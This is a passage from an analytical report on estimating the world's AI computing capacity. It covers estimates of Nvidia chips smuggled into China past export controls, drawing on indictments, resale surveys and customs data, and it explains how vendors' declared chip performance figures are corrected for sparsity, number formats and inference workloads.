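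| Chips that Nvidia keeps for its own use | No large cluster known | No |
| Consumer GPUs used for AI | No public total | Not in data-centre revenue |

Diverted chips, the subject of the next section, are also part of the residual and already in declared sales.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue excludes consumer GPUs. Gaming cards and everything else outside data centres made up 12% of the company's 2024 revenue, but gaming cards usually cost much less per operation than data-centre chips. If all of that 12% came from gaming cards, and they provided five times as much capacity per dollar, their theoretical capacity would equal about 68% of the capacity Nvidia sold to data centres that year.

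Nobody appears to have measured how much of that capacity people use for AI. If the share is 1%, gaming cards would add about 0.7% to Nvidia's data-centre capacity for the year, and if it is 10%, about 7%. The lower end seems more likely, because most people buy gaming cards to play games and the cards are hard to combine into large clusters. The evidence supports little more than an allowance of zero to a few percent.

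## Estimating chips diverted past export controls

Diverted chips don't add to the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded their sale, but they make a large difference to China's share. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China. Each change gave Chinese buyers more reason to get chips some other way.

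### How the chips reach China

Most known cases begin with a lawful sale. A server maker sells machines to a company in Southeast Asia that claims it will use them there. The buyer may be a shell company or a small cloud company with real data centres. Brokers then send the machines on to China. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. The charges are unproven. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes one alleged shipment in that case, in which 27 servers worth $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China.

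Such sales can be discovered by accident. In November 2026, Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre because a Chinese company had offered it as collateral for a loan and listed the serial number, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced the rack to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte had obtained export permits and signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

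An estimator can look for diverted chips where they leave the legal supply chain or where someone sells them in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, does both and combines the results.

### Adding up the known cases

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

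| Alleged source or smuggler | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Seven smaller cases | 8,200 | 7,900 |
| Epoch AI's total (rows are rounded) | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The first two cases account for nearly 90% of the compute, and both are uncertain. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. The only shipments to China they specify are $510 million worth in April and May 2025, but they allege that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.

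The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, but the shortfall doesn't show where they went. Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of them being there.

If no Megaspeed chips and only half of the Supermicro servers reached China, the documented total falls from 282,000 to about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's statement that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 therefore depends heavily on undetected diversion.

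### Allowing for undetected diversion

To include the missing cases, Epoch AI discounts the documented total for false or exaggerated allegations and divides by a detection rate:

diverted compute = documented compute reaching China × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate

The documented cases total about 190,000 H100e, using the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI's central value for reporting accuracy is 80%, which leaves about 153,000. At a detection rate of 25%, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

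| Assumed detection rate | Diverted compute, from the same 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The low detection rates produce the upper end of the interval. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 80% changes the estimate eightfold, while counting all 50,000 Megaspeed chips as diverted, rather than none, changes it less than twofold.

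Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than it resembles drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use records to uncover earlier shipments. This is a sensible reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rate is 15% or 50%. Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for the rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60%, with a median of 24.5%, in a footnote. The simulation probably used the footnote's range, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%.

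Later reporting suggests that the April 2026 list missed many diverted chips. In November, The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this. The chips were H100s, H200s and some A100s, whereas Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be mostly Blackwells, so the two groups may overlap little. If the allegation is true and the shipments happened by the end of 2025, the documented total would be around 500,000 H100e. The detection rate rises as investigators find more cases, so dividing this new total by the earlier rate of 25%, which gives 2 million H100e, would overestimate how much was diverted.

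Searching trade records for named chips reveals very little of the diversion. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, found only $13.4 million of diverted GPUs in transactions from 2022 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is about 0.5% of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme. C4ADS (2026) warns that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips the records explicitly name.

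### Estimating from resale in China

Epoch AI's second estimate starts with the sellers:

diverted chips = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through vendors

Selling these chips is not illegal in China, so vendors advertise openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumes there were 38–150 vendors that year and uses a wider range of 20–200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It mostly assumes that each vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 for the months of the H20 ban, when the Financial Times reported that one reseller had handled almost $400 million of chips.

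The middle values for 2024, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, for a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of diverted chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. Before that adjustment, the lowest values for both inputs would give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the highest would give 1.8 million. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the reporting leaves the total very uncertain. A few very large vendors could account for most of the market, and reporters have spoken to only a minority of the sellers they counted.

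Over the two years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Overlapping reports and the combined estimate

The same shipment can appear in both an indictment for its diversion and a news report about its resale in Shenzhen. The Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in the three months of the H20 ban, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. Many of the servers in that report came from Supermicro, and others from Dell and Asus. Some of the Supermicro servers could be the ones in the indictment, but nobody outside the investigations can tell how large the overlap is.

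Every diverted chip has to leave the supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI's figures for diversion and resale are estimates of the same quantity. Adding their medians would give 1.23 million H100e but count most of the chips twice. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, with more weight on diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. This gives a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

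The main risk of double counting among the diversion cases is that Megaspeed may be the unnamed front company in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI thinks they are different companies because Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia and from Aivres, a server maker other than Supermicro.

The combined interval is probably too narrow because it treats the errors in the two estimates as independent. Averaging independent draws makes extreme results rarer, so the interval's lower end of 290,000 is higher than the lower end of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000). But both estimates rely on much of the same journalism, and if reporters exaggerated the trade or missed a large part of it, both would be wrong in the same direction.

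### What Malaysian and Chinese customs recorded

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear both in Malaysia's export figures and in China's import figures. Economists call these paired records mirror trade statistics, and a large gap between them can be a sign of smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

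Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap well. Someone sending restricted servers out of Malaysia has a strong reason to hide them, but the Chinese importer has much less reason to, since China doesn't enforce American export controls. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had declared them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October, officers seized another 30 servers with a similar false label, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If either shipment had reached China and been declared accurately there, it would have added to China's server imports but not to Malaysia's server exports.

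Lawful trade can open a gap too:

- Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they are going. If a Malaysian factory sends an ordinary server to Hong Kong and a trader sends it on to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.
- The two customs services may classify the same equipment differently, for example as a server in one country and as computer parts in the other.
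- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values don't. This normally adds only a few percent.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but over two years this makes little difference.

Indirect routes and classification might explain a good part of the sixfold gap between the two figures, which is too large for freight and timing to explain. The totals also don't show which servers contained restricted chips.

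Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap is smuggling, it accounts for only part of Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100e. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, $3.2 billion buys roughly 100,000 chips. With the same mix of models, that is about 180,000 H100e, or just over a quarter of the estimate. The share would be smaller if importers declared the prices that smuggled chips fetch in China, which are often 1.5 to 2 times the original. The rest would have to come by other routes or under other labels. The trade figures make it more plausible that diversion is in the hundreds of thousands of H100e, but they can't distinguish between 300,000 and a million.

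Malaysia's own imports are weaker evidence of diversion, because import records don't show whether the chips later left the country. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) relays figures showing $6.45 billion of GPU imports in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.9 billion in all of 2024. The surge raised fears of rerouting, but Malaysia was also building data centres.

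### Earlier estimates

In an earlier report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call this data "patchy and likely unreliable", and different sellers may well have listed the same chips.

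Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, started from the CNAS figure to make an estimate for 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same H100e unit as Epoch AI, so their results are easy to compare.

| Median estimate | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
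| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025 is about 23% higher than CNAS's in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes a more powerful mix of chips. It estimates that Hoppers made up about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024, compared with CNAS's 67%, and that Blackwells made up about half of the 2025 total. The Supermicro indictment and Financial Times reporting both support a large Blackwell share.

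The three estimates don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor count and most of its range for sales per vendor from CNAS. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the main new evidence.

### Nvidia's objections

Epoch AI's list includes the Hao Global case, in which a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reports that Nvidia insisted in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a position that is now very hard to defend. Jensen Huang also once claimed that Nvidia's Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle, but the rack in Shanghai is of a type that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

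Nvidia also argues that building data centres from smuggled products is "a losing proposition". This may be partly true, since a buyer who can't get official support or spare parts may have more chips out of service. That would reduce how much work the smuggled chips do without changing the number of chips.

Nvidia has stronger grounds for objecting to the Megaspeed figure. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from Megaspeed, covering $13.3 billion in deals for Nvidia hardware. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters* notes that the records don't show any of the hardware reaching China, and many of them fit an ordinary chip-rental business. Megaspeed has denied any wrongdoing. Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025, but Bloomberg found $787 million in later imports, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Those imports cast doubt on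 how well the cut-off worked, but they don't show that the chips went to China.

### How diversion changes China's total

Diverted chips make up about 3% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and about 5% of Nvidia's share of that total. They are among the 3.36 million H100e whose owners are hard to identify, so assigning 660,000 H100e to China reduces that group by about a fifth.

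The effect on China's total is much larger. Excluding diverted chips, that total is about 1.12 million H100e. Huawei accounts for about 710,000 and Cambricon for about 35,000, both in 2024–25. Nvidia's legal sales, mostly H20s and H800s, add roughly 375,000, which we estimate by combining the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* with its total of about 220,000 H100e for the H20.

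| Diverted compute (H100e) | China's total | Diverted share of China's total | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 million | 0% | 6% |
| 290,000 | 1.41 million | 21% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.78 million | 37% | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.72 million | 59% | 14% |

In Epoch AI's central case, diverted chips make up "roughly a third" of China's compute. The share also depends on Huawei's output, and would be about half if Huawei made only the 200,000 chips that the US Commerce Department estimated for 2025.

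Leaving out diverted chips can also change which company seems to supply most of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source when diverted chips aren't counted. Including 660,000 diverted H100e brings Nvidia's total to about 1.03 million H100e, still well ahead of Huawei's.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. This separate estimate fits the table reasonably well, but it is only a loose check because it runs to a later date and customs records may miss smuggled chips.

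Legal imports could soon add more compute than smuggling. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. If these were all H200s, they would provide more compute than Epoch AI's central estimate for two years of smuggling. But Mathur notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the orders had the status "not shipped", so an estimator shouldn't count them as imports.

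### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

None of these totals include chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes how some Chinese engineers have carried suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on rented servers. The servers' chips stay in Malaysia and belong to someone else, so they add to the compute China uses but not to what it owns.

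This use could be substantial. Megaspeed's records include a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more, both involving a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Each system cost about $3.45 million, which matches the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems were these racks, the two contracts cover about 76,000 chips, or 190,000 H100e. The records don't show how many were delivered or who used them.

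Until recently, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. New rules restricting their use of these chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has already cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Blackwell chips. If more companies do the same, China will use less compute while owning the same amount.

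## Correcting the performance figures that vendors declare

Every H100e figure combines a number of chips with a speed that the chip's designer advertises. Epoch AI's database of AI chips, *Machine learning hardware*, takes these speeds from the designers' data sheets. An advertised speed can mislead if the designer calculates it on more generous terms than H100e allows, or if the chip falls further short of it in practice than the H100 does of its own. Estimators can correct the first problem almost exactly, but they know much less about the second.

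### How designers calculate a peak rate

A peak rate is the product of three numbers: how many matrix units the chip has, how many operations each one completes per clock cycle, and how many cycles the clock runs in a second. The H100 has 528 matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. In one cycle, each can multiply 1,024 pairs of 8-bit numbers and add the products to running totals. By convention, a multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so each unit completes 2,048. The rated clock speed is 1.83 billion cycles a second:

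528 × 2,048 × 1.83 billion ≈ 1,979 trillion operations a second

The performance figure that a vendor declares is an upper bound because it assumes that every matrix unit has numbers to multiply in every cycle and that the clock never slows down. In a real program, the units often wait for numbers to arrive from memory or from another chip.

### Sparse matrices and shorter numbers

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists an 8-bit rate of 3,958 trillion operations per second, with a note that the figure assumes sparsity. If two of every four neighbouring entries in one of the matrices are zero, the chip can skip half the multiplications and finish in half the time. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Most models don't have zeros in this pattern, so the correction is to use the dense rate, which assumes no skipping and is half the advertised rate for the H100.

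The error is largest when an estimator mixes sparse and dense rates. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system has a sparse 8-bit rate of about 10,000 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's dense rate gives 5 H100e instead of 2.5. For the 3 million Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025, this would add 7.5 million H100e to the estimate.

Halving doesn't work for every vendor, however. Amazon advertises a sparse rate of about 5,200 trillion for Trainium2, which is four times the dense rate. An estimator who halved it would rate the chip at 1.3 H100e, twice the correct figure, and overestimate the total compute of Amazon's 1.4 million chips by about 0.9 million H100e.

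Shorter numbers also raise the advertised rate, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations a second each time the length of the numbers halves. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. Comparing that with the A100's 16-bit rate makes the B200 look 29 times as fast, but it is about 7 times as fast when both chips use 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI avoids this problem by taking each chip's highest rating for numbers of 8 bits or more.

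When a chip's 8-bit rate is hard to find, halving its 4-bit rate can give the wrong figure. The method works for the B200, whose 8-bit rate is 4,500 trillion operations per second. But Nvidia designed the GB300 to be especially fast at 4 bits, so its rate is 15,000 trillion at 4 bits and only 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. Halving the 4-bit rate would overstate the GB300's 8-bit capacity by 50%.

Huawei's figures have a similar gap. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating for the Ascend 910C, so it assumes 1,500–1,600 trillion operations per second, about twice the 16-bit rate. If the 910C were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, the 600,000 chips that Epoch AI counts for 2025 would provide about 240,000 H100e instead of 460,000. The assumption is reasonable because the older 910B's 8-bit ratings are twice its 16-bit ones, but a large part of Huawei's total depends on it.

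### Dies, packages and variants

The 6 million Blackwells on Jensen Huang's slide were dies, two to each chip package. The rating of 2.5 H100e applies to the package, so multiplying it by 6 million would give 15 million H100e, twice the correct amount. The estimator can count dies instead by halving the rating. Nvidia has used both units. It first called its Rubin rack the NVL144, after the number of dies, and later the NVL72, after the number of packages.

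Chips with the same name can also differ in speed. Nvidia rates a GPU in a GB200 or GB300 system about 10% higher than a standalone B200 or B300, and Epoch AI uses the higher rating for all Blackwell GPUs. If a third of them were standalone, the estimate of their total capacity would be about 3% too high.

The differences are larger for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Reports most often give 320 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but Epoch AI found ratings from 280 to 400 trillion for different versions. At 8 bits the range is 560–800 trillion, or 0.28–0.40 H100e. The 600,000 or so 910Bs in Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 therefore provide between 170,000 and 240,000 H100e. Nobody outside Huawei knows how many of each version it made, so Epoch AI draws a rating from the whole range in its simulation. This is sensible, and the remaining uncertainty is under 0.5% of the world total.

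### The Siyuan 590

Cambricon's Siyuan 590 shows how much a chip's performance rating can vary when there is no reliable data sheet. We know fairly precisely how many were sold in 2025, about 110,000, but Epoch AI found four conflicting descriptions of the chip's speed.

| Reported figure | Implied 8-bit rate (trillion a second) | H100e per chip | H100e for 110,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Roughly 80%" of an A100 | 499 | 0.25 | 28,000 |
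| 512 trillion operations at 8 bits | 512 | 0.26 | 29,000 |
| Export-control score of 4,493 | 562 | 0.28 | 31,000 |
| 345 trillion operations at 16 bits | 690 | 0.35 | 38,000 |

The last row assumes that the chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Comparing the chip with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, gives the same 0.35.

Epoch AI uses the 512 trillion figure, which comes from a press article and fits the first row well, at 82% of the A100's rate. The 345 trillion figure appears on a slide reportedly from a keynote by Cambricon's co-founder, so it may be closer to an official figure. It would make the Siyuan 590 about 11% faster than an A100 on paper. Both the 345 trillion and the "80%" could be true if the "80%" describes how fast the chip runs real programs, since a chip with a higher rating can still be slower in use.

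Epoch AI's choice therefore looks slightly cautious. Using the slide's figure would raise the estimate of Cambricon's 2025 capacity by about a third, an increase of only 10,000 H100e.

### Rates that chips reach in practice

Suppose every chip in the world reached 70% of its dense peak rate. The total in H100e wouldn't change, because the H100 would also be at 70% and the two shortfalls would cancel. A correction is necessary only when a chip falls short by a different proportion from the H100:

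corrected H100e = H100e on paper × (share of peak the chip reaches ÷ share of peak the H100 reaches)

In *TPUv7*, SemiAnalysis reported matrix-multiplication tests designed to maximise speed. Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their peak, its Blackwell chips between 70 and 80%, and AMD's MI300 series between 50 and 70%.

The main cause is that a chip with all its matrix units busy can draw more power than its limit allows at the clock speed Nvidia and AMD use to calculate their peak rates. The chip then slows its clock, which engineers call throttling. If an H100 slowed from 1.83 to 1.5 billion cycles a second, its maximum would fall from 1,979 to about 1,620 trillion operations a second. Power use also depends on the numbers in the matrices. Transistors use most of their energy when they switch between 0 and 1, so a test on matrices full of zeros needs less power and gives a misleadingly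 high speed.

Software also causes losses. A program divides a large multiplication into blocks and distributes them among the chip's processors. The H100 has 132 processors, so 132 equal blocks all finish together, but with 133, one processor must do a second block while the other 131 wait, and the chip runs at about half its peak. Programmers can avoid this by choosing a suitable block size for each chip and each matrix, but the work takes time. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* tells customers that if a model runs more slowly than tests of the bare chip suggest, the software needs more work.

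In an earlier SemiAnalysis test, from December 2024, the H100 reached about 1,280 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 65% of its peak. AMD's MI300X reached about 990 trillion, or 38% of its peak of 2,615 trillion. Based on declared peaks, an MI300X is worth 1.32 H100e, but in this test it was worth 0.77. Applying the same correction to all of AMD's chips from 2024 would reduce their estimated capacity from roughly 550,000 H100e to about 320,000.

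That correction may already be out of date, because better software can make a chip faster without changing its peak rate, which is fixed when the chip comes out. A measured correction therefore needs to include the date of the measurement.

Even a large correction to the declared performance of AMD's chips would change the world total by only about 1%. A small correction to Blackwell's would change it more because there are so many Blackwell chips. If Blackwell reaches 75% of its peak and the H100 reaches 80%, the 3 million Blackwells shipped by October 2025 provide about 7.0 million H100e instead of 7.5 million.

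Neither set of SemiAnalysis figures includes Amazon's or Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis argues that Google's ratings are less inflated than Nvidia's, since Google made TPUs mostly for itself and had little reason to exaggerate. That is plausible, and it would mean that H100e undercounts TPUs. Chips from designers other than Nvidia make up about a third of the world total. The total would be about 7% too high if they all fell a fifth further short of their ratings than the H100 does, and about 7% too low if they all came a fifth closer. Without good measurements, it is better to leave the ratings alone and add a few percent to the total's uncertainty.

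### Why peak rates misjudge inference

Inference means running a trained model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers that it learned in training, from memory. The time per token is at least the larger of two quantities:

- operations needed ÷ peak rate
- bytes to read ÷ memory bandwidth (the bytes a chip can read from its memory each second)

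A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Producing a token takes about 140 billion operations, which an H100 could do in 0.07 milliseconds at its peak rate. But the H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds. The matrix units would be busy for about 0.3% of the time, and doubling their speed would not noticeably speed up token production.

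Companies reduce this waste by serving many requests at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. In this example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 simultaneous requests. However, each request needs its own cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far. With long texts, these caches fill the memory long before the chip is serving 300 requests. SemiAnalysis found that long conversations with AI agents can force a system to move part of the cache to slower memory.

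Nvidia's H200 is a useful test case because it has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and differs only in its memory. The two chips are therefore equal in H100e, but not by other measures.

| Measure | One H200 is worth this many H100s |
|---|---|
| 8-bit peak rate | 1.0 |
| Throughput in Amazon's guidance to cloud customers | 1.1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4 |
| Memory capacity | 1.8 |
| Throughput on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters | up to 1.9 |
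| Epoch AI's inference index | about 3 |

The throughput on the Llama model comes from *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) relays Amazon's guidance. The improvement can exceed the increase in memory because the model's parameters take up a fixed amount of memory. If they occupy 50 gigabytes on each chip, an H100 has 30 gigabytes left for caches and an H200 has 91 gigabytes, about three times as much.

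Estimates of China's compute also depend on whether chips are compared by arithmetic or by memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e by arithmetic, but its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's. The H20s in China are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s by arithmetic and about 1.7 million by memory bandwidth alone.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index (IPI), an alternative to H100e that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The IPI estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Each chip's score is a multiple or fraction of the GB300's.

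In Li's model, every request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index. This workload favours chips with a lot of fast memory and chips that can use numbers with fewer bits, which take up less memory.

By this measure, a GB300 is equivalent to about 25 H100s or 8 H200s, although its 8-bit rate is only 2.5 times that of an H100. Nexithon Technologies also reports that a GPU in a GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an ordinary server, even though both use the same generation of silicon. The rack connects 72 GPUs closely enough to share the work of running one model, while the server connects eight.

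Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to Epoch AI's sales estimates to compare the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The world's 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold over that year, while its capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips provided half of the 8-bit capacity but 73% of the inference capacity. Per H100e, Blackwell chips therefore provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as other chips.

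The 90% interval for the growth is narrow, 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, not the choice of workload or the accuracy of the model, which are probably larger sources of error. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, an AI model from Moonshot AI, a GB300 achieved only about half of the predicted throughput. If every chip falls short by half, the error cancels out, as it does with peak rates. If only the GB300 does, it is equivalent to about 12 H100s instead of 25. One test on one type of chip isn't enough to tell which is true. The index also doesn't account for how mature each vendor's software is, so it probably overstates the performance of chips from Nvidia's rivals.

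The IPI also makes it more important to know how many of Nvidia's 4 million Hoppers were H200s. The split doesn't affect the total in H100e, but the Hoppers would have the inference capacity of 160,000 GB300s if they were all H100s and 500,000 GB300s if they were all H200s.

The fast growth is unlikely to last, because moving from Hopper to Blackwell gave an unusually large improvement. In Li's model, the next Nvidia chip, the VR200, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

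### Tests on real systems

MLPerf, organised by the industry group MLCommons, is the best-known set of independent tests. Companies run standard models on their own systems and submit the results. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of results for its own chips, includes enough detail to compare the GB300 and B300 per GPU.

| Model | GB300 (tokens a second per GPU) | B300 (tokens a second per GPU) | Ratio |
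|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 8,661 | 8,791 | 0.99 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 14,530 | 13,937 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 271 | 246 | 1.10 |

All the GB300s in the table were in 72-GPU racks and all the B300s in eight-GPU servers, so Li's figures suggest a ratio of about 1.9. The actual ratios are much closer to the 10% difference in peak rates. On a fourth model, which also processes images, the ratio was about 1.6. The ratios are probably lower than Li's figures suggest because these tests use much shorter texts than Li's 262,000 tokens, so memory and communication limit speed less. For short tasks, peak rates may predict inference speed fairly well.

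MLPerf can't replace H100e in a world total. Taking part is voluntary, so an estimator can't count on finding a result for every chip, and each company tunes its own software. Results also depend on how many users the system is serving. Nexithon Technologies reports that in a newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips produced 48,929 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests. At that load, each user got about 32 tokens a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five simultaneous requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but total output fell to 804.

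Storage can make a large difference too. WEKA, a storage company, and the neocloud Nebius ran 512 simultaneous coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. The server produced 3.7 times as many tokens when they added extra storage for its caches. Without the extra storage, 60% of the work of reading input was reprocessing earlier text. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but it illustrates that inference capacity depends on the whole system and not just its chips.

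Vendors' comparisons can be more favourable to new chips than Li's index. Nvidia claims that GB300 racks can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. A GB300 uses more power than an H200, so the claimed maximum advantage per chip would be even greater than 20 times, whereas Li estimates 8 times. As "up to" indicates, Nvidia chose the most favourable result from AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed.

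### The export-control measure and memory bandwidth

American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which for most chips is the peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts. The rule specifies the rate for dense matrices, so the higher rates that vendors declare for sparse matrices don't raise the score. Published scores are consistent with this. The H20's score of 2,368 is 296 (its dense 8-bit rate in trillions of operations a second) times 8, and the Ascend 910B's 5,120 is 320 (its 16-bit rate) times 16.

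TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which removes most of the advantage of quoting speeds for shorter numbers. The B200's TPP is 36,000 at both 4 bits and 8 bits. The H100's is about 15,800, and dividing another chip's TPP by this usually gives its H100e. The GB300 is an exception because its 4-bit rate is unusually high. Its TPP is 60,000, or 3.8 times the H100's, but it counts as only 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI uses TPP to calculate performance per dollar, so those results aren't fully comparable with its H100e totals.

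TPP has the same weakness as H100e for inference, because it does not measure memory. So when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in 2025, it defined the restricted chips by their memory bandwidth and the speed of their connections to other chips.

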